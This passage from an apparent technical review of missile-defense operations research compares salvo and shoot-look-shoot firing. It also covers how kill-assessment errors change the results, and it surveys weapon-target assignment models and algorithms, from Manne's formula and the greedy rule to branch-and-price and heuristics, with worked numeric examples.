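In all these models the threats are identical, so the defense spreads its fire evenly within each round, as it does in a single salvo. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* that this is also best over repeated rounds when the defense fires the same number of interceptors in each. This holds whether the goal is to clear the raid quickly, to clear it before a deadline, or to waste as few shots as possible on threats that need no more.

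Chen and colleagues show that when one of two threats is harder to destroy, its share of the first salvo should increase with the number of firing rounds left before the deadline. In their model, the defense must fire its full quota every round, even when only one threat remains. The model therefore suits a defense limited by its rate of fire better than one short of interceptors.

Wilkening uses shoot-look-shoot to calculate how many interceptors to buy, assuming two rounds and accurate kill assessment. If a single salvo would need n interceptors per warhead, he fires s of them in the first round and the other n − s at each warhead that survives. For a single-shot kill probability of p = 0.7, the first round should be one interceptor per warhead when n is at most 5.33, the same boundary that Atkinson and Kress's formula gives for two rounds. In his example of ten warheads with n = 4, firing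 one interceptor and then three at each survivor uses 19 on average, compared with 40 for a single salvo.

Wilkening's figure of 19 interceptors assumes that three warheads, the average number, survive the first round. Wilkening says that a more accurate calculation would use the whole distribution of survivors. More than three warheads survive in 35 percent of attacks, and the plan then calls for more than 19 interceptors.

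Decoys reduce the saving if interceptors are less likely to destroy a decoy than a warhead, because more decoys then survive the first round and draw a second salvo. Wilkening assumes in his charts that p against decoys is a third of p against warheads. For ten warheads and 15 decoys that the defense can't tell apart, firing four interceptors at every object would take 100. "One, then three" takes 47.5 on average if decoys are as easy to destroy as warheads, but 68.5 under his assumption.

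The five models differ in what they assume, which limits how far any one result carries over.

| Model | How threats arrive | Rounds | Kill assessment | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soland | Together, number known | Several | A look between rounds | Least expected damage to the target |
| Wilkening | Together, number known | Two | Accurate | Fewest interceptors for a set chance of no leakers |
| Atkinson and Kress | One at a time, number uncertain | One to three in the examples | Always right about interceptors | Few leakers and few interceptors |
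| Atkinson and colleagues | A single threat | Several | Takes time in the full model | Lowest cost for a set kill probability |
| Chen and colleagues | Together, number known | Until the raid is cleared or a deadline passes | Always right | Speed, success by a deadline, or least waste |

### The time a look takes

For a second shot, the first interceptor has to finish its flight, the sensors have to judge the result, and another interceptor has to reach the threat before it passes the keep-out altitude. Take the earlier example of a warhead that will pass that altitude in 60 seconds. For the assessment, the task force behind the Defense Science Board's *Science & Technology Issues of Early Intercept Ballistic Missile Defense Feasibility* (2011) assumed 20 seconds. (The Board advises the U.S. secretary of defense.)

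| Step | Salvo | Shoot-look-shoot |
|---|---|---|
| Ready the launcher | 9 seconds | 9 seconds |
| First flight | 20 seconds | More than 20 seconds |
| Kill assessment | None | 20 seconds |
| Second flight | None | 20 seconds |
| Total | 29 seconds | More than 69 seconds |

The salvo fits into the 60 seconds, but shoot-look-shoot does not, even if the crew readies the second missile during the look. The first interception has to happen at least 40 seconds before the second, so the first flight takes more than 20 seconds. At the first interception, a warhead moving at 3 kilometers a second is at least 120 kilometers farther back on its path than at the second, which is beyond the 100-kilometer range that Herrera and Foltynova give for Patriot's radar. A cruise missile flying at 250 meters a second covers only 10 kilometers in 40 seconds, so a look is much easier to fit in.

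This is why short-range defenses often have to fire salvos. Atkinson and Kress note that a defense may get only one chance at a rocket or mortar bomb, and Wilkening assumes that the lower layer of a regional missile defense has time only for salvos.

An attacker can also deny the defense time to look between shots by launching from closer in. In an example from Atkinson and Kress, the defense has time for one round of fire against a short-range launch and three against a long-range launch. Closer launchers are easier to find, so the attacker launches fewer missiles. If it could launch 12 on average from short range and 18 from long range, short range was a fairly safe choice, largely because it forced the defense to use more interceptors. If it could launch only six from short range and p was 0.7, long range was clearly better.

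The Defense Science Board's task force considered whether U.S. forces should try to intercept regional missiles early, soon after their motors burn out. It concluded that early interception was not a useful goal in itself. A large battlespace makes it possible to look between shots, and the defense can extend it at either end, by shooting sooner or by remaining able to shoot late.

The task force illustrated the value of shoot-look-shoot with a raid of 30 missiles and p = 0.85. It calculated that a salvo defense needs three interceptors per missile for a 50 percent chance of no leakers and four for a 90 percent chance. Firing one first and the rest only after a miss lowers the averages to 1.3 and 1.45. By the salvo formula, however, two interceptors per missile are enough for a 50 percent chance and three for 90 percent. With these corrected numbers, a look still saves a large share of the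 interceptors, 42.5 and 57 percent, compared with 56 and 64 percent in the report.

The task force then mapped where in Europe the defense would have time to shoot, look and shoot again. It assumed three ships and one land site in Romania, all armed with versions of the Navy's SM-3 interceptor. With a slower interceptor, the defense could protect most of Europe with salvos, but shoot-look-shoot was possible only in small pockets behind each site. A faster interceptor, placed only at the Romanian site, made shoot-look-shoot possible across nearly the whole region.

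Those maps assumed that sensors never delayed a launch. With realistic radars, including a large one in eastern Turkey, the same coverage required a second land site in Poland and all sites sharing their data. When the task force limited each site to its own radar, shoot-look-shoot disappeared everywhere, and only small areas behind the two land sites had any protection.

Shoot-look-shoot can require more interceptors in total than salvo fire because it requires more sites. Wilkening points out that each site protects a smaller area with shoot-look-shoot, since the second interceptor has less time to fly. Covering the continental United States this way would typically take four to nine sites. An attacker could aim everything at one site's area, so each site needs enough interceptors for the whole attack. At 19 per site, the total is 76 to 171 interceptors, compared with 40 for a single site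 that fires salvos. Wilkening therefore doubts that shoot-look-shoot is worthwhile for a small national defense.

His comparison covers a defense with one type of interceptor. The Defense Science Board considered a two-layer defense with a look between the layers. It would fire cheaper regional interceptors early at intercontinental missiles, then fire the expensive U.S.-based ones only at the survivors. If the U.S.-based interceptors have a p of 0.8, firing a salvo of three at each of ten missiles gives about a 90 percent chance of no leakers. Firing two regional interceptors at each missile first could cut the total cost by about half, even if their p was only 0.4 and each cost a third as much as a U.S.-based one. But this would require much faster regional interceptors than the Navy had and very accurate kill assessment.

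Atkinson and colleagues also found that the number of rounds matters most. They recommended earlier detection and longer-range interceptors, and found that faster kill assessment improved performance too.

### Mixed forms

Many firing plans combine salvos with a look. "One, then two" is also called shoot-look-shoot-shoot, and "two, then one" is also called shoot-shoot-look-shoot. In the models, "two, then one" is wasteful, but the models assume that every planned round of fire will take place. A commander may have reason to doubt that, since a launcher can fail or a warhead can maneuver.

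Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the second round of firing never happens. If each interceptor has a kill probability of p = 0.7, "one, then two" lets 5.4 percent of threats through and "two, then one" lets 3.3 percent through. Starting with two interceptors uses about half an interceptor more per threat on average, which may be worthwhile when defending a city or a ship.

A look can also use resources, such as radar time. Glazebrook and Washburn derive the average cost of firing a group of shots, looking, and repeating until the target is dead. By their formula, at p = 0.7, it is better to fire one shot before each look unless a look costs more than about 2.3 interceptors, in which case it is better to fire two.

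Some defenses have no time to launch a second interceptor after a look, but can still redirect one already in flight. Pryluk, Shima and Golan (2016) developed a method for this case in *Shoot-Shoot-Look for an Air Defense System*. The defense launches a second group of interceptors before it knows the results of the first. The method chooses where the second group should fly, adjusts those positions while the sensors assess the first interceptions, and then assigns the interceptors to the surviving threats. It bases these choices on how far each interceptor is expected to miss each attacker, which depends on the interceptor's guidance and the geometry. Pryluk, Shima and Golan found that the method could raise the chance that the defended target survives, or provide the same protection with fewer interceptors.

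Shoot-shoot-look saves time more than it saves interceptors, because the second group is already in the air and the defense can't recall it. For ten threats and 20 interceptors at p = 0.7, the chance of stopping the whole raid would be 39 percent if no interceptor can change targets after launch, and 87 percent if every interceptor in the second group can reach any survivor. A real system would fall between these figures, depending on how far its interceptors can turn.

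Jamming, decoys and lasers give the defense another reason to save interceptors for later salvos, because they may stop a threat before the defense has to fire. Atkinson and Kress call these soft measures and treat them as free and unlimited. If the soft measures are effective enough, the best plan is to skip the early salvos. If the attack is also too large for the interceptor stock, the best plan is to fire one interceptor at each threat in the last salvo. These results hold only if jamming does not interfere with the interceptors, so Atkinson and Kress separately analyze the case in which the defense has to jam first and fire afterward.

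### When the kill assessment is wrong

A kill assessment can be wrong in two ways. In a *false kill*, the defense decides that a surviving threat is dead and stops firing at it. In a *missed kill*, it decides that a dead threat is still alive and wastes an interceptor on it.

A defense that fires once, looks, and fires again if needed lets 9 percent of threats through when each shot has a kill probability of p = 0.7 and the look makes no errors. If the defense mistakes 10 percent of surviving threats for dead ones, more get through. The first shot fails with probability 0.3, and the threat then gets through either because the defense wrongly judges it dead (0.1) or because the defense fires again and misses (0.9 × 0.3). The leak rate is therefore 0.3 × (0.1 + 0.27) = 0.111. Over ten threats, the average number of leakers rises from 0.9 to 1.11, and the chance of stopping them all falls from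 39 to 31 percent.

Missed kills affect the number of interceptors instead. If the defense also calls 10 percent of dead threats alive, it fires a second shot at 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 of threats because they survived and at 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 because of the error. Average use is 1.34 interceptors per threat, against 1.3 with perfect assessment. (The increase is small partly because false kills prevent some second shots that the defense should have fired.)

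Errors of this size matter much more when the defense aims for a very low leak rate. The table shows the share of threats that get through at p = 0.7.

| Survivors called dead | One, then one | One, then two | One, then four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.0% | 2.7% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 3.0% | 0.54% |
| 5% | 10.1% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.4% | 3.2% |

With a 10 percent false-kill rate, at least 3 percent of threats get through however many interceptors the second salvo contains, because the defense wrongly counts those threats as destroyed and doesn't fire at them again. A single salvo of three, which needs no assessment, lets 2.7 percent through. To get below 3 percent and still assess between salvos, the defense must fire more in the first salvo, which gives up much of the saving in interceptors.

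The Defense Science Board found that false-kill rates of only a few percent could cancel the benefit of shoot-look-shoot. Its example uses 30 missiles and p = 0.85, and assumes that missed kills are ten times as common as false kills. For a 90 percent chance of no leakers, each missile can have at most a 0.35 percent chance of getting through. If the defense mistakes 3 percent of surviving missiles for dead ones, firing one interceptor at each missile in the first round already leaves a 0.15 × 0.03 = 0.45 percent chance. The defense therefore has to fire two interceptors at the majority of the missiles in the first round. It also fires again at the 30 percent of dead missiles that it mistakes for live ones. On average it uses more than 2.3 interceptors per missile, compared with three for a plain salvo.

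A stricter standard for calling a threat dead produces fewer false kills but more missed kills. The Board's task force said that defenders generally choose the stricter standard, since a wasted interceptor is a smaller loss than a live warhead that nobody shoots at. It also wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated false-kill rates as low as shoot-look-shoot would need.

Navy researchers worry much less about false kills. Atkinson and colleagues consider them very unlikely in ship defense, because a missile speeding toward a ship is hard to mistake for a dead one. Both views can be right, because a badly damaged cruise missile falls into the sea or veers off, while in space the pieces of a broken warhead stay on roughly the same path as an intact one. So models that assume perfect kill assessment, like Atkinson and Kress's, are more convincing for cruise missiles and drones than for warheads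 in midcourse.

The defense can use even unreliable reports to decide where to fire next. Glazebrook and Washburn prove that, with identical interceptors and threats of equal value, always firing at the threat most likely to be alive gives the highest average number of kills. Suppose each interceptor has a kill probability p of 0.7, and the defense calls 10 percent of live threats dead and 10 percent of dead threats alive. After one shot, a threat called alive is alive 79 percent of the time, and one called dead is alive 4.5 percent of the time. If there are no more looks, the rule is to fire three more interceptors at each threat called alive before firing one at a threat called dead.

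This rule maximizes the average number of kills, which can lower the chance of destroying every threat. It can also make the defense switch constantly between targets, which is a drawback when time is short. The review describes work by Aviv and Kress on rules that switch less often and perform almost as well.

The look between shots can show more than whether the threat was destroyed. Washburn describes shoot-adjust-shoot, in which an observer reports how far each shot missed and the shooter corrects for an aiming error common to all the shots. The nearest equivalent in missile defense would be to correct a faulty track, or switch to another type of interceptor, before the second launch.

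Looking between shots could help with the shared failures that limit a salvo. Suppose that for 5 percent of threats, a fault makes every interceptor miss, and that each interceptor otherwise has a 0.7 chance of hitting. A salvo of two lets 13.6 percent of threats through, and so does shoot-look-shoot if the second interceptor has the same fault. If the crew uses the look to choose a second interceptor without the fault, 10.1 percent get through. But the crew must recognize that the miss was not just bad luck, and one miss seldom gives them enough evidence.

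## Matching interceptors to threats: the weapon-target assignment problem

When all the threats are alike and all the interceptors are alike, the defense only has to decide how many interceptors to fire at each threat. In a mixed raid, it must also decide which interceptors to fire at each one. An interceptor may be good against ballistic missiles and poor against drones, and a threat heading for a hospital matters more than one heading for an empty field. According to Kline (2017), in *Real-Time Heuristic Algorithms for the Static Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Manne expressed this choice in one formula in 1958, following a talk by Flood the year before.

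*The Weapon-Target Assignment Problem* (Kline, Hill and Ahner, 2019) surveys the formulas and algorithms that researchers have built on Manne's. It separates static problems, in which the defense knows every threat and fires everything at once, from dynamic ones, in which it fires in stages or expects more threats later. The static problem is simpler, and programs for the dynamic one often solve static problems repeatedly as a step.

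### One total to minimize

Number the interceptors i = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the threats j = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The formula uses three quantities:

- Vⱼ is the value weight on destroying threat j.
- pᵢⱼ is the single-shot kill probability of interceptor i against threat j.
- xᵢⱼ is the decision. It equals 1 if the defense fires interceptor i at threat j, and 0 if it doesn't.

The problem is then to choose every xᵢⱼ so as to

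minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

subject to Σⱼ xᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every interceptor i

The product Π runs over all the interceptors. An interceptor fired at threat j contributes its chance of failing, 1 − pᵢⱼ, and every other interceptor contributes 1, because any number to the power zero is 1. The product is the chance that threat j survives everything fired at it. This is the salvo formula again, except that each shot can have its own p. Multiplying this chance by Vⱼ and adding over all the threats (Σ) gives the expected value that gets through. The second line is the constraint that the defense can use each interceptor at most once.

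For example, if the defense fires interceptors with p = 0.7 and p = 0.8 at a threat worth 10, the threat survives with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and adds 0.6 to the total. Manne grouped interceptors by type, so xᵢⱼ was the number of type i to fire at threat j, limited by the stock of that type. The two forms are equivalent because three interceptors of one type are three interceptors with the same p.

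The formula assumes that shots fail independently, and it puts no value on an interceptor left in the launcher. In *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Norkin (2026) solved a case with 14 threats and 65 interceptors of three types. The survival probabilities in the solution show that the plan used all 65 and sent 17 interceptors with a p of 0.03 at a single threat. A commander would probably keep those 17. To address this, Norkin adds the cost of every interceptor fired to the total, so that the defense fires one only if it saves more value than it costs. The value weights are then harder to set because they have to be in the same unit as the price of an interceptor.

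Researchers have added other conditions, such as a limit on the number of interceptors per threat or a minimum chance of destroying a particular threat.

### The greedy rule

The simplest method assigns interceptors one at a time, always choosing the pairing that lowers the total most. Operations researchers call this the greedy rule, or maximum marginal return.

Suppose three threats are worth 10, 6 and 3, and the defense has five interceptors, each with p = 0.7 against any of them. The table shows how much each additional shot at a threat lowers the total.

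| | Threat worth 10 | Threat worth 6 | Threat worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interceptor | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Second interceptor | 2.1 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Third interceptor | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

The greedy rule takes 7.0, 4.2, both 2.1s and 1.26. It assigns two interceptors each to the threats worth 10 and 6 and one to the threat worth 3, which leaves an expected value of 2.34. No other plan for five interceptors does better, because these are the five largest numbers in the table. The greedy rule finds them because each column shrinks from top to bottom and a shot at one threat doesn't change the numbers for the others.

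This rule works whenever the interceptors are interchangeable, meaning that they all have the same p against any given threat, though p can differ between threats. Hosein and Athans (1990), in *Preferential Defense Strategies. Part I*, proved that the rule is optimal for any problem of this form in which each further shot adds less than the one before. It is also very fast, because a program only has to keep the next gain for each threat in a sorted structure and take the largest.

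The rule can fail when the interceptors differ. For example, two interceptors might face two threats worth 10 each. Interceptor A has p = 0.9 against threat 1 and 0.8 against threat 2. Interceptor B has p = 0.8 against threat 1 but only 0.1 against threat 2.

| Assignment | Left of threat 1 | Left of threat 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1, B at 2 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| A at 2, B at 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
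| Both at 1 | 0.2 | 10 | 10.2 |
| Both at 2 | 10 | 1.8 | 11.8 |

The greedy rule starts with the largest single gain, assigning A to threat 1, which removes 9. B can then remove 0.8 more from threat 1 or 1 from threat 2, so it goes to threat 2, leaving a total of 10. The best assignment sends A to threat 2, where its shot is slightly worse, so that B can go to threat 1, where it is more effective. This leaves 4. The chance of destroying both threats is 64 percent under the best assignment and 9 percent under the greedy one.

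The program in the Raytheon patent by Barnes, which gives the highest-priority threat the most effective weapon, has a similar weakness. The two threats have equal value weights, so the outcome would depend on how the program breaks the tie. The total left is 10 if threat 1 comes first and gets A, and 4 if threat 2 does.

The greedy rule always destroys at least half as much value as the best assignment. If all of the best plan's shots were added to the greedy plan's, each added shot would gain no more than the greedy rule got from the same interceptor, because the rule chose that interceptor's largest gain at the time and gains only shrink as shots accumulate. So the best plan can't destroy more than twice as much value as the greedy plan. In the example, the greedy rule destroys a value of 10 and the best assignment 16. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because a defense is meant to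 limit the value that gets through. If A always worked and B always destroyed threat 1 but never threat 2, the greedy rule could let through a value of 10 where the best assignment lets through nothing.

### Saving places instead of destroying threats

Manne's formula puts the value on threats. A defense usually cares about the places they are aimed at, and when several threats are aimed at one place, the best plan can be very different. Hosein and Athans therefore attach the weight to the place and

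maximize Σₖ Vₖ × Πⱼ [1 − πⱼ × (1 − p)^xⱼ]

Vₖ is the value of place k, and the product runs over the threats aimed at it. xⱼ is the number of interceptors fired at threat j, and πⱼ is the chance that threat j destroys the place if it gets through. Each bracket is the chance that the place survives one threat. If every place has only one threat aimed at it, this is the same problem as Manne's.

In *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, Hosein and Athans worked through a raid of 100 threats on ten equally valuable places, with ten threats aimed at each. The defense has 200 interceptors, each with a kill probability of p = 0.7, and a threat that gets through destroys its place with probability 0.8.

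| Interceptors per threat | Interceptors for the place | Chance that it survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Practically zero |
| 1 | 10 | 6% |
| 2 | 20 | 47% |
| 3 | 30 | 80% |
| 4 | 40 | 94% |

The first ten interceptors achieve almost nothing, because the place is lost unless the defense stops nearly all ten threats. The next ten add 41 percentage points, and the ten after that add 33. Interceptors are therefore most effective in blocks of 30. The defense has enough for six such blocks, with 20 left over. The best plan fires three interceptors at every threat to six places and two at every threat to a seventh, and leaves three places undefended.

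| Plan | Average number of threats that get through | Average number of places that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Two interceptors at every threat | 9 | 4.7 |
| Three places undefended | 32.5 | 5.3 |

If the weights are on threats and are all equal, the best plan is to assign two interceptors to each threat. It lets through fewer than a third as many threats as the other plan but saves fewer places. Hosein and Athans call this *subtractive* defense, because it thins out the attack, and call selective defense *preferential*. They point out that an attacker who aims several threats at each place is in effect trying to make subtractive defense useless.

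The greedy rule does much worse here than in Manne's problem, even though the interceptors are interchangeable. After the first shot, every further interceptor adds more at the place that already has some than at a new one, so the rule fires 130 interceptors to defend the first place and the other 70 to defend a second. That saves 2.0 places on average instead of 5.3.

Hosein and Athans fixed this by straightening the curve. They counted each of the first 30 interceptors at a place as adding an equal share of the 80 percent, then applied the greedy rule to the straightened curves, which produced the plan that saves 5.3. Their method also shows that no plan can save more than 5.36, so a better plan could add little. When interceptors are interchangeable, dynamic programming can also find the exact answer by treating the places one at a time, as Norkin notes for a similar model.

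Preferential defense requires more information than subtractive defense, because the defense has to know which place each threat is aimed at. Hosein and Athans conclude that subtractive defense is the best option when the defense can't tell. A warhead that maneuvers late can therefore take away the advantage of preferential defense, because the defense may have used its interceptors on threats to the wrong places.

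### What NP-completeness means

Checking every assignment is feasible only in small cases. With 20 interceptors and 20 threats, there are 20^20 possible assignments, or about 10^26. A computer that checked a billion per second would need more than three billion years.

Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the problem with unlike interceptors is *NP-complete*. The term applies to yes-or-no questions, in this case whether any assignment leaves at most a given value, say 4. Answering may be hard, but checking a proposed assignment only requires working out its total. NP is the class of questions for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of questions that can be answered quickly in the same sense. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a quick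 method for any one of them would provide a quick method for all of NP. An algorithm that quickly solved every case of weapon-target assignment would therefore prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

Writers on missile defense have often read more into the proof than it establishes. It does not show that the computing time of every optimal algorithm grows exponentially, as Hosein and Athans concluded, or that no method's time can grow as a fixed power of the problem's size, as Kline's thesis concluded. Ruling out fixed-power growth would also require a proof that P and NP differ, and even that would not establish exponential growth, because some growth rates lie between the two.

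The result also concerns the hardest cases as the problem grows without limit. It does not predict the running time for 65 interceptors and 14 threats, which Norkin's laptop solved to a close approximation in 0.185 seconds. It does not apply to special cases either. The greedy rule solves the problem quickly when interceptors are interchangeable. If the defense may fire at most one interceptor at each threat, the product in Manne's formula becomes a sum, and the problem reduces to the ordinary one of assigning workers to jobs, which computers solve quickly at very large sizes. A plan within a fraction of a percent of the best may also be easy to find even when the best plan is not.

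### Finding the best assignment

Exact methods guarantee the best answer. Most begin by removing the product from the formula. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Methods for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, trace this step to a paper by Manne, who credited it to Dantzig.

The step uses logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Give each interceptor a score of −ln(1 − pᵢⱼ) against each threat. An interceptor with p = 0.5 scores 0.69, one with 0.7 scores 1.20 and one with 0.9 scores 2.30. If yⱼ is the sum of the scores of all the interceptors fired at threat j, the threat survives with probability e^(−yⱼ), and the problem becomes

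minimize Σⱼ Vⱼ × e^(−yⱼ)

Each term is now a smooth falling curve that depends on a single number. The second step, *linearization*, replaces the curve with straight lines that touch it at chosen points and otherwise run below it, so the approximation gives a lower bound on the true minimum. Standard software for linear problems with whole-number decisions can solve it. Norkin used lines that touch the curve at whole-number values of y, which understates a threat's chance of surviving by at most 0.076. Lines that join points on the curve lie above it between those points and give an upper bound. Solving both versions therefore brackets the true minimum, and using more points narrows the bracket.

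Taking logarithms helps even with software that can handle nonlinear formulas. Kline (2018), in *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*, notes that the commercial solver BARON wrongly reported an optimum about 21 percent of the time on Manne's original formula and was more reliable on the logarithmic version.

*Branch and bound* finds the best assignment without checking every one. The program picks a pairing and splits the problem into the assignments that include it and those that don't. For each branch, it calculates a floor, a total that no assignment in the branch can go below. The program discards the whole branch if the floor is higher than the total of an assignment it has already found.

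In the example with interceptors A and B, suppose the program has found the assignment that leaves 4. It then considers the branch in which A goes to threat 1. It calculates a floor for this branch by allowing B to be fired at both threats at once, which leaves 0.2 of threat 1 and 9 of threat 2. Since 9.2 is more than 4, the program drops the branch without assigning B.

The floor has to be close to the true minimum, or the program discards too little. Ahuja and colleagues tested four ways of calculating it. The best, which used linearization, came within about 2 percent of the true minimum in every test and usually within half a percent, though it was also the slowest. With it, they solved a problem of 80 interceptors and 80 threats exactly in about 16 hours on an ordinary 2003 desktop computer. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, the version of their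 paper published in 2007, reports that no earlier exact method could solve even a problem of 20 against 20.

Their running times depended as much on the ratio of interceptors to threats as on the size of the problem. With 80 interceptors and 160 threats, another of their methods needed only 0.06 seconds. This is probably because the best plan seldom fires twice at the same threat when there are so many, so the problem is nearly the easy one of assigning workers to jobs. With 40 interceptors and only ten threats, the linearized floor took more than five minutes and the other methods did not finish.

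*Column generation* starts from a different description of the problem. Instead of deciding about one interceptor at a time, the program chooses a complete set of interceptors for each threat. Researchers call each possible set a column. The value left by a set is a plain number that the program can work out beforehand, so no product remains in the formula. The only condition is that no interceptor may appear in two chosen sets. The example has four sets for each threat:

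| Set | Left of threat 1 | With prices added | Left of threat 2 | With prices added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 8.8 |

Eighty interceptors form about 10^24 sets, too many to list. Column generation instead starts with a few sets and solves that small problem, allowing fractions of sets. The solution gives each interceptor a marginal value, which measures how much the total would fall if the defense had another like it. The program then looks for a set, for any threat, whose leftover value plus the marginal values of its interceptors is low enough to improve the solution. If it finds one, it adds the set and solves again. If none exists, the fractional solution is the best possible over all sets, including those never listed.

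At the table's prices of 5 for A and 2 for B, the cheapest set for threat 1 is B alone, at 4, and the cheapest for threat 2 is A alone, at 7. Every assignment therefore totals at least 11. Prices make up at most 7 of any assignment's total, because the defense can use each interceptor only once. So every assignment leaves at least 11 − 7 = 4, and the assignment that leaves 4 is the best.

In larger problems, the solution may contain fractions of sets, and the program then has to branch. *Branch-and-Price*, by Barnhart, Johnson and colleagues, describes in general how to combine column generation with branch and bound. Kwon, Lee and colleagues applied this method to a form of weapon allocation in *A branch-and-price algorithm for a targeting problem* (2007). Lu and Chen's 2021 exact algorithm, which Norkin describes as fast, also rewrites the problem using a very large number of yes-or-no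 decisions.

In *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025) added cuts, which are extra conditions that rule out fractional solutions without ruling out any real assignment. Their program found exact solutions in seconds to problems that had previously taken hours, and it could handle 10,000 interceptors and 10,000 threats on a laptop. Another exact method, branch-and-adjust, uses a linearized formula that it corrects during the search. By 2022 it had reached 1,500 interceptors and 1,000 threats, but after two hours at that size it had only come within 2 percent of the optimum.

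### Faster methods without a guarantee

*Heuristics* look for a good assignment without proving it is the best. Many start with something like the greedy plan and improve it. Ahuja and colleagues built a first assignment and then searched for exchanges that would improve it, in which one interceptor moves from its threat to a second threat, an interceptor there moves to a third, and so on around a ring of up to eight threats. In the example with A and B, a single swap turns the greedy plan into the best one.

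Kline's dissertation repairs the first plan differently, by forbidding some of its pairings and solving the problem again. Forbidding A against threat 1 produces the assignment that leaves 4. Kline also developed a rule for finding pairings that rank high for both the interceptor and the threat, which makes an interceptor less likely to take a shot that another could make nearly as well.

The table compares measured results.

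| Method | Interceptors and threats | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and colleagues, branch and bound | 80 and 80 | 16 hours | Exact |
| Ahuja and colleagues, exchanges | 80 and 80 | 0.16 seconds | Within 0.0003% |
| Ahuja and colleagues, exchanges | 200 and 400 | 2.5 seconds | No measurable gap |
| Kline (2017), heuristic | Among the largest then in use | 0.03 seconds | Similar to one of the best earlier heuristics |
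| Branch-and-adjust (2022) | 1,500 and 1,000 | 2 hours | Within 2% |
| Norkin, linearization | 65 and 14 | 0.185 seconds | Close approximation |

The times are only roughly comparable because the computers differ. The test problems may also be less extreme than real ones. Ahuja and colleagues used random numbers because the real data are classified, and they drew every p from between 0.6 and 0.9. That range excludes pairings as poor as B against threat 2, although a short-range interceptor facing a ballistic missile might well have a p near zero.

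Whether a defense needs heuristics depends on its deadline. The launch order has to go out well before the missile arrives, within the first 31 of the 60 seconds in the earlier example, so Kline's definition of a "real-time" method as one that finishes within the missile's flight is too generous. The software may also need to solve the problem several times as tracks improve.

Carrasco Vidal, in *Eficiencia computacional vs. optimalidad en la asignación de arma-blanco*, compared an exact method with a heuristic for naval use. The heuristic's plan was 9.7 percent worse, but the exact method took 137 times as long, and Carrasco Vidal concluded that heuristics are more practical. The ratio alone doesn't support this, because if the heuristic takes a millisecond, the exact method takes about a seventh of a second, and a crew has time for that.

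*Developments of weapon target assignment*, a Chinese survey by Li, Chang and colleagues (2023), also recommended exact methods only for small and medium-sized problems without urgent deadlines, and rule-based heuristics when time is short. Bertsimas and Paskov's results weaken that advice, at least for the static problem. The survey's argument for rules is stronger when the constraints are complicated, such as when ships have to coordinate their weapons with each other's radars, because such problems are often hard to write as a standard formula.

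One reasonable compromise is to compute the greedy plan first, so that a usable assignment is always ready, and then improve it for as long as time allows.

### The best plan for uncertain numbers

An exact algorithm finds the best plan for the numbers it is given. If those numbers are guesses, falling a few percent short of the optimal plan may matter much less than an error in the kill probability p or in the value weights.

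Errors in the value weights of threats are fairly harmless when interceptors are plentiful. If interceptors are interchangeable and each has kill probability p, a threat gets a second shot before another gets its first only if it is worth more than 1 / (1 − p) times as much. That ratio is about 3.3 for p = 0.7 and 10 for p = 0.9, so with good interceptors, a planner who weights a threat at 10 instead of 8 will often get the same plan. Even when the plan differs, if every weight is within 20 percent of its true value, the plan leaves at most 1.5 times (1.2 / 0.8) as much surviving threat value as the best one.

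When interceptors are scarce, a tiny difference in weights can decide which threats the defense ignores. In Hosein and Athans's example, all ten places are worth the same, so any three of them could go undefended. Raising the weight of an undefended place by 1 percent would guarantee it a defense. Its chance of surviving would rise from almost zero to 80 percent, while the total value saved would hardly change.

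If nobody can estimate the weights, Norkin suggests maximizing the chance of destroying every threat, which requires no weights. This can change the plan. Suppose there are two threats, worth 10 and 1, and four interceptors with p = 0.7. Manne's formula assigns three interceptors to the first threat and one to the second, which minimizes the expected value of the surviving threats but stops both only 68 percent of the time. Norkin's version assigns two to each and stops both 83 percent of the time. But it treats the two threats as equally important, which is also a judgment about value. It also can't distinguish between plans when there are fewer interceptors than threats, because the chance of stopping every threat is then always zero.

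An error in p affects the two versions of the problem differently. If all threats have the same value and all interceptors the same p, Manne's formula spreads the interceptors evenly whatever p is, so a wrong p makes the forecast wrong but the plan is still the best one. In the place-saving version, the plan depends on p. The table shows how many of the ten places in Hosein and Athans's raid of 100 threats survive on average under three plans, for different true values of p.

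| Plan for the 200 interceptors | True p = 0.5 | True p = 0.7 | True p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at every threat | 1.1 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| Three places undefended (best for 0.7) | 2.2 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| Six places undefended, five at every threat to the others (best for 0.5) | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

A commander who plans for p = 0.7 expects to save 5.3 places. If p is really 0.5, the plan saves 2.2, while another plan would have saved 3.1. If p is really 0.9, the plan needlessly leaves three places undefended and loses 2.3 more places than necessary. Estimates of p vary so widely that a range of 0.5 to 0.9 is not extreme. Solving the problem exactly, instead of with the straightened curves, could save at most 0.06 more places.

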